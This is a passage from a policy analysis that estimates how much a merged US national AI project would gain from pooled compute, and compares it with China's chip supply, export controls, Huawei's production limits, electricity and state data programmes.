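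The two methods agree because an Apollo-sized budget was close to what American companies were already on course to spend, about $230 billion a year on average. The project would therefore add few chips to the country's total. Its advantage would come from putting the country's chips under one organisation and using them all for a single training run. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would gain about a year, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, even if the share going to its biggest run stayed the same.

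The other year presumably comes from giving that run all of the project's chips, and it deserves less weight. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, not final training runs. A project that gave every chip to one run would have to suspend its experiments and stop serving customers for 100 days.

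Berg and Ho's figure for power also looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW, and thought that gas plants already planned for 2027, with 8.8 GW of capacity, could supply it. But they reached 7.4 GW by multiplying by 0.4 for utilisation, and a chip that achieves 40 per cent of its rated speed in training still draws most of its rated power. Without that factor, the figure is 18.5 GW.

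OpenAI's disclosures support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100e, and at that rate 27 million H100e would need about 30 GW. If chips became 40 per cent more efficient in each of the next two years, as Berg and Ho assumed, a fleet made up entirely of the newest chips would still need about 15 GW. The largest single sites are far smaller. Epoch AI gives about 1.1 GW for the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A project could spread a run over several sites, and Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the hardest case, but power would still limit the project sooner than they expected.

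They raised several doubts themselves. Developers normally scale up in stages, using trial runs to check whether a method still works at the next size, and no budget lets them do all the stages at once. They suggested that this was partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. They also left out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices. A government might be most willing to start such a project during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia would be least able to supply the chips.

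The supply of chips has since grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and world capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Roughly 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If that share and growth rate hold, the United States would have about 30 million by the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho expected it to have 27 million. Private companies have driven this growth without a national project, though no single laboratory has more than a fraction of the total.

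### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is the source of the 16 million, which allows three months for newly sold chips to go into service. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. The five American laboratories with the most compute, taken together, probably used less than half. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each:

| Laboratory | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Main source of chips |
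|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

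The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the world's working stock. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how those companies divide their chips between frontier research and other uses.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of all the AI chips sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Merging the laboratories would therefore combine their rental agreements, and the project would still depend on the same few companies that own the chips.

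The combined computing power would also be spread across different kinds of chips. Most of Google's is in its own chips, called TPUs, while Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips and OpenAI relies on Nvidia. Engineers would have to adapt their software before one training run could use all three, but they could run separate experiments on them much sooner.

### Turning chips into months

The arithmetic that follows comes from no published source, although its inputs are Epoch AI's. Let k be the pooled compute divided by what the largest laboratory has alone, and let r be the factor by which that laboratory's compute grows in a year. After T years of ordinary growth it would have rᵀ times its present compute. It would match the pool when rᵀ = k, so the time gained is

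T = ln(k) / ln(r)

If, as the May figures suggest, the five laboratories use less than half of 16 million H100e and OpenAI uses 1.7 million, their combined compute is less than 4.7 times OpenAI's (k < 4.7). OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate (r = 4) the gain is at most about 13 months. Under the September estimates, k is 3.5 and the gain is about 11 months. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its estimated range, it would be the largest laboratory, k would fall to 2.8, and the gain would be about nine months.

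The next table shows how the answer changes with both inputs. Its last row assumes the government takes every AI chip in the country, including those now used to serve cloud customers and select advertisements.

| What the project pools | k | Gain if r = 5 | Gain if r = 4 | Gain if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories, September estimate | 3.5 | 9 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Five laboratories, ceiling from the May estimate | 4.7 | 12 months | 13 months | 17 months |
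| All AI compute in the United States | 6.6 | 14 months | 16 months | 21 months |

Even total requisition adds only about five months to the September estimate at r = 4, because the gain depends on the logarithm of k. Each doubling of the pool therefore adds the same number of months, whatever the pool's size.

A month of growth in compute is worth less than a month of lead over China, because better methods also drive progress. If methods and compute each contributed half of all progress, a jump equal to 11 months of compute growth would be worth about five and a half months of progress. A larger pool of compute would also allow more experiments, which might speed up the search for better methods and would make that figure too low. Either way, three months of disruption during the merger would cancel out a good part of the gain.

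Pooling also raises compute only once. After the merger, the project has k times the compute of the largest laboratory, and no American rivals remain to absorb. Its position then depends on how fast its compute grows. If a separate company would have multiplied its compute by g each year and the project multiplies its own by only h, the project loses its whole advantage after ln(k) / ln(g/h) years. With k at 4.7, the advantage lasts about 5.4 years if yearly growth falls from fourfold to threefold, and about 2.2 years if it falls to twofold. With k at 3.5, the times are about 4.4 and 1.8 years.

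The 5.4-year case favours the separate companies. Growing fourfold a year for that long would multiply OpenAI's compute about 1,700 times, far more than the chip industry is on course to supply. Laboratories have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. The world's stock of computing capacity about tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the five laboratories kept growing fourfold a year while the American stock grew threefold, they would be using all of it in a little over two years, merged or not. The choice might then be between threefold growth with separate companies and twofold growth with a merger, in which case a k of 4.7 would last 3.8 years.

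If a merger brings an immediate jump in computing power but slower growth afterwards, whether it is worthwhile depends on when the race ends. Someone who expects AGI within two years can reasonably accept the slower growth, but someone who expects a ten-year contest should care far more about the growth rate.

### What the chips are doing now

Centralising could slow the growth of computing power because most of the pooled chips are already used for other work, which helps pay for new chips. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI. If every laboratory divided its compute this way, a project that stopped serving the public could double its research compute, equivalent to another six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, but it would lose the revenue from those customers.

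By the autumn of 2026, compute was costing OpenAI and Anthropic nearly as much as their combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports. Anthropic's spending was equivalent to close to $40 billion a year. Revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs, so investors still pay for part of the expansion. But a government that closed these businesses would need to find roughly $90 billion a year to keep their existing chips running, before buying any new ones.

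A project that took compute from outside the AI laboratories would displace other work. Just over half of Google's compute for machine learning in 2026 goes to its cloud business, whose customers include other AI developers. Epoch AI lists biology, robotics, image generation and smaller language models among the likely uses of the world's remaining chips. Outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks that improving those systems could easily add tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue, which pays for its chips. Long-term contracts cover much of the cloud capacity, so a project would have to buy out the customers or get the government to override their contracts.

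AI companies sometimes rent computing power from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved computing power from the smallest of the five laboratories to one with faster-growing demand, without a merger. If such deals continue, the leading laboratory will have a larger share of the country's computing power, and a government will gain less by pooling the rest.

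Expected revenue also matters because the hyperscalers can no longer pay for new data centres entirely from current income. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year and the cash from their operations by about 23 per cent. In their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its own spending. The others drew on reserves or raised money from investors who expect people to pay for AI later. A project that kept its best models secret would remove much of the reason to invest. The compromise that Hadshar and Davidson sketched would do less damage, because private companies could go on selling the models.

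### Could the government outspend the market?

An advocate of centralising can reply that the state does not need customers, so it could order factories and power plants at the start without waiting for returns. Private investors prefer to build in steps and wait to see what each step earns. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this would soon slow the growth of compute, because larger projects take longer to finish. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch AI accepted that massive public spending might shorten these times, but said there was little evidence on how much.

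The reply is right in principle. A lead over China may be worth more to the country than any company can earn from it, and in that case private investors will spend too little. How much too little depends on what they are spending now, and since 2025 they have been much bolder than the argument supposed. OpenAI's spending on compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, and in 2026 it planned to triple it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the capital spending that the four largest companies forecast for 2026:

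| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is about three times the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho gave their national project. The comparison is rough because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's spending includes warehouses. A narrower measure counts only investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks inside the United States. Juniewicz (2026) found in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that this investment reached about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, equal to NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. The four companies'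 spending has risen steeply since then, to more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

To add more computing power than the market will supply, Washington would have to fund a programme the size of Apollo on top of the one companies are already funding. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. An extra $244 billion would raise the 2026 figure by about 30 per cent. If that bought 30 per cent more compute, the gain would equal two to three months of growth under the formula. The money would add more to the project's computing power than to the country's, because the project could outbid other buyers, many of them American.

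Extra money probably would not buy 30 per cent more compute, at least not quickly. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald notes. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Manufacturers have already sold almost all the AI memory they will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz. The Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI chip, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. The price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30 per cent by May 2026. In these conditions a large new buyer mostly pushes up prices. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded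 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

That could change before the end of the decade. The combined free cash flow of the four companies in Fitzgerald's table fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capital spending cut within six months, PYMNTS reports. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off.

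If private spending stalls around 2028, a government that kept spending could add a lot of computing power, particularly if it had ordered memory plants and power stations years earlier. It could finance them through loans and advance purchases under the Defense Production Act, without merging any AI laboratories. The new plants and power stations could supply five competing laboratories as easily as one.

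## How much computing power China can mobilise

At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in China had the combined computing power of about 2 million H100 chips, not much more than the equivalent of 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese government can influence where companies build data centres, subsidise their electricity and press them to buy Chinese chips. It can do much less about the shortage of advanced chips, because China lacks the machines and memory to make enough of them. The claim that China would win a contest to mobilise computing power before about 2030 therefore looks weak, unless the US sells it the chips.

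### What China has

The United States has acquired roughly seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures, which include the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips worth about 660,000 H100 equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's stock, which implies a total of about 2 million.

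Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It raised that total to allow for undetected smuggling and lowered it for false allegations and chips that never reached China, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling is detected.

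Two unproven cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with leading a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other case rests on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it had imported. The missing chips may not be in China.

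ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips by source and includes those that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
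| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk took many of its figures for legal sales and Huawei's output from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the estimates were independent. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips that they are barred from buying, and much of the rented compute is in South-East Asia. Beijing could not requisition those chips, and Washington could try to cut off access to them, so a Chinese national project could not count on them in a crisis.

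Even if Beijing had merged every Chinese laboratory at the end of 2025 and given the new project every AI chip in the country, including those serving customers, the project would have had about 1.2 times OpenAI's compute and a third of what the five largest American laboratories were using between them. Supply outside China has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPUs it makes for Google. That is about as much compute as China had accumulated by the end of 2025.

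### How the export controls work

The American controls cover finished AI chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make both. In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips than the banned models but about the same arithmetic performance. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them before a tighter rule stopped the sales a year later.

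Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic performance of the company's H200, but it can move data in and out of its memory quickly (it has high memory bandwidth), so it is much better at inference than at training. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

The controls on manufacturing do more lasting damage. They bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms. They also bar Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Enforcement has been patchy. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese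 companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the memory controls took effect. Some of China's domestic production since then has therefore relied on foreign parts.

The rules on finished chips have changed direction several times since. Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, and calculated that China could not make that much computing power itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

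An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would more than double the stock that China had at the end of 2025. The three million figure is McGuire's assumption, not a record of sales. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders' regulatory status was still unresolved. Exporters have to show that their sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That could be hard to show, because AI memory is nearly sold out for the next two years.

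The administration acted partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which would make the controls less useful. Supporters of sales add that American chips would take customers away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, rejected that argument when the administration was considering sales of a different Nvidia chip, the B30A. It expected Beijing to create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Nvidia sold, and said the equipment controls limited how many Huawei could make. If that is right, sales would give China more compute without slowing its chip industry much. The American government could then do more to limit Chinese compute by refusing export licences than by merging American AI laboratories.

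### Why Huawei cannot make enough chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. China is short of both advanced logic dies and HBM.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, or about 6 per cent at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. The Institute for Progress made a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production, which the Hudson Institute cites.

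Each chip is weaker partly because of how it is made. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower, costs more and creates more defects.

Defects hurt large chips most. If they fall at random with density D, the share of working dies of area A is roughly

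Y = e^(−DA)

If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei cut the size of the dies in its AI chips from about 665 to 400 square millimetres in 2026. On the same illustrative assumption, the change would raise the share of dies that work from 18 to 35 per cent.

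Memory is currently the tighter limit. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, half would use slower, cheaper memory. About 430,000 would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025, 80,000 would use memory smuggled in 2026, and only 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. The stockpile will probably run out during the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

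The next table splits that gap into the usable HBM each company can get and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's total advantage over Huawei if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM.

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | About 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | About 100-fold |

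Chinese mobilisation has the best chance of working in memory. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is on course to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It has enough money and customers. Its shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has since signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. This expansion would cut the memory gap from 73-fold to 11-fold, but would only halve the gap in total computing power because China is falling further behind in the performance of each chip.

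The forecast assumes that SMIC stays on its current class of manufacturing process until the end of the decade, because Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. It also assumes that Huawei gets 65 to 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM, with the rest going to rivals such as Cambricon. Smuggling more HBM would increase Huawei's output, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

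Huawei made a little over three-quarters of the Chinese-built compute in ChinaTalk's count. If that share holds, Chinese manufacturers will add about 1.1 million H100e in total in 2026. Smuggling at Epoch AI's rate for 2025 would add almost 500,000 more. In this rough projection, China's total would reach about 3.6 million, not counting any H200s. OpenAI would reach 3.5 million if it doubled its compute and 5.2 million if it tripled it, and it had been growing faster than either rate.

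### What Beijing can direct

The Chinese government has more influence over where data centres go and what they buy. Its East Data, West Compute programme encourages companies to build in the interior, where land and power are cheaper, and to send work there from the crowded east. Many of the western sites mainly do storage and ordinary computing, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* says the programme is worsening the shortage of AI chips by raising demand while supply remains tight.

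The government also wants to link the sites. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that connects 40 cities through more than 34,000 miles of optical fibre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post by Introl, reports the operators' claim that the combined machines achieve 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but the claim lacks independent confirmation. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,243 miles through fibre, which is a long delay for chips that must exchange results thousands of times during a training run. The network would be more useful for sending separate jobs to whichever site has spare capacity.

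Officials also push data centres towards Chinese chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent to large facilities that use them. Beijing went further by restricting the H20, which reduced the compute available to Chinese laboratories when they were already short of it. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. Beijing may also have deliberately accepted the loss to win customers for Huawei. On either reading, the state used its power over compute for an aim other than getting its laboratories to the frontier quickly, and a national project would not necessarily end such conflicts between aims.

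Building ahead of demand can leave capacity unused. In 2025 journalists described many newly built local data centres as largely idle, though reliable figures are scarce. In the Horinger New Area of Inner Mongolia, reported rack occupancy is about 76 per cent, so about a quarter of the space has no servers. This figure does not measure how heavily the installed chips are used. An empty rack wastes less than an idle chip, and the racks may be empty because China is short of chips.

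Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, drew 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relied partly on satellite images of the site's cooling towers. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100e, more than half of what the whole of China had at the end of 2025. Two years earlier, in August 2024, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100e, roughly the size of Huawei's.

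### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories have used Huawei's chips much more readily for inference than for training. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that more than 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Huawei's programming tools crash often and are poorly documented, and the company has had to send engineers to help customers move their code to its chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with those engineers' help, and went back to Nvidia.

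Results have improved since. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and reportedly used them for some of its training. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concluded that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later stage of training. The evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage that needs the most computation.

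Meituan's LongCat is better evidence that Chinese chips can do the whole job. The company says it trained the model on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and token:

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

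Meituan's training run used about half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Cunningham calculated that 50,000 older Chinese chips could finish the run in about 33 days if they achieved 30 per cent of their rated speed while running. Meituan's account is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it. The finished model performs well below the leading models.

A larger training run would also be possible. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run may account for only a fifth of the work of developing a model, so a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for most of a year. Epoch AI estimates 2026 production of the 950DT at about 320,000 chips, so Beijing could equip three to six such programmes by deciding who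 receives them. Central allocation would help in this way, but a run of K3's estimated size uses only about a twentieth of the compute that Grok 4 is speculatively estimated to have used.

Nvidia's advantage also depends on the task. A GB300 does about as much inference as three to five Ascend chips, but as much frontier training as eight to ten. Memory often limits the speed of inference, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory. Pre-training depends more on arithmetic speed. It also requires thousands of chips to exchange updates throughout, so one slow or faulty machine can hold up the rest.

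China's 2 million H100e therefore provide less computing power for training than their rated total. By their specifications, about three Ascend 910Cs match one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so at a training ratio of eight or ten to one, the Huawei chips deliver only about a third of their rated performance. Applying the same discount to every Chinese-made chip in ChinaTalk's count would reduce those 904,000 H100e to about 300,000, and the stock inside the country from 1.8 million to 1.2 million. This adjustment is crude because the other Chinese brands may do better or worse than Huawei.

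Fragmentation further reduces the computing power China can use. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia use different software, number formats and links between chips, and engineers have published little evidence of training one model across several brands. Dozens of Chinese developers also share the supply. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support, which makes large clusters of them harder to maintain. A national project could take chips away from weaker developers, but a government order would not make the different brands compatible.

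Scattered chips are less of a handicap for work that does not need a single large cluster. That includes much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on such work, China's stock of chips will become more useful.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 4,400 in the United States. That year it also added more than 400 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States, although much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors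 and cloud infrastructure.

Cheap power helps China make up for its inefficient chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At that rate, all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need about 1.8 GW, less than 0.2 per cent of China's average electricity output, so China could power many times more chips than it can make. Nvidia's 2026 chips would need about 26 GW at OpenAI's rate, or around 5 per cent of average American electricity output if they all went to the United States. The newest chips use less power, but American companies still have good reason to worry about electricity supply, whereas the concern for Chinese companies is chip supply.

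China may also be able to build faster than the United States. In TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, contrasts American delays with what he describes as extraordinarily quick construction in China. Huang has a commercial interest in persuading Washington that China is a formidable rival worth selling to. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of construction to full operation, whereas Colossus 1, in Tennessee, doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The shortage of chips may have slowed Huawei down, in which case Horinger is a poor test of how quickly China can build.

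### How China could catch up

Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei already sells a system with 384 chips and plans to ship one with 8,192 at the end of 2026. The larger system cannot connect every pair of chips at full speed, so its performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The larger system suits models such as Kimi K3, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few at a time.

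Huawei has announced a still larger cluster made of 64 of these systems. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its training performance as 524 exaflops, or 524 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about 265,000 H100e, more than three times the size of Horinger. Connecting chips is probably Huawei's greatest technical strength, but the cluster would need about 524,000 of the 950DT, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for production of only about 320,000 in 2026.

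China's prospects improve towards the end of the decade. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2030. Nvidia will probably have made several times that many in 2028, so the United States would keep its relative advantage. But 16 million H100e is about as much AI compute as the whole world had in operation at the end of 2025. If AGI needs a certain amount of compute, and better methods keep reducing that amount, China could build AGI with a small share of the world's chips.

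After 2030 China may also have its own advanced lithography machines. Until then Huawei plans to get around its manufacturing limits with LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on another. It aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process by 2031. It will try the method on phone chips first, because both dies in a stack have to work and smaller dies are less likely to have defects. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic on a better process in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked AI chip.

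A state that can pay for years of failed attempts may be well suited to this kind of work, although China's chip funds have lost money on bad projects. American export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one important type, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies are also developing substitutes, so controls on these machines would probably delay Huawei more if they were imposed before the substitutes were ready.

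## Data and adoption under state direction

A government that is short of chips can still try to help its AI companies by giving them data they could not collect themselves and by pushing people and businesses to use their products. China does both more deliberately than the United States. Its police data measurably helped facial-recognition companies, but frontier language models learn mostly from material that no government holds. Adoption could matter more if the contest lasts long enough for widespread use to make a country richer or stronger.

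### Police video and commercial software

The best evidence that state data helps private AI companies comes from Chinese police contracts. A company that wins a contract to supply facial recognition often gains access to video from street cameras, and sometimes to pictures labelled with names. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can train an algorithm on this data and later adapt it for shops that want to track their customers. But working for the police also occupies engineers who could have been writing commercial software, so a contract might raise or lower a company's commercial output.

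Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured the net effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software that each company registered with the government. Companies that win police contracts tend to be older and better funded than those that don't, and a contract brings money and connections as well as data. The economists therefore compared only companies whose first contract came from a public security agency. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Of these companies, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

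Their model was

y_it = Σ β₁T (T_it × Data_i) + Σ β₂T T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y is the number of commercial products that company i has released by half-year t. T is the number of half-years between t and the company's first contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. α accounts for anything that affected every company in the same half-year, γ accounts for lasting differences between companies, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β₁ then measures the extra software that came with a data-rich contract.

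A data-rich contract had added about 1.0 commercial products after one year. After three years it had added about 1.9, an increase of 20.2 per cent on the earlier level, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 for this figure. The same companies also released about 2.9 more products for government customers, so they did not neglect the commercial market to do the police work.

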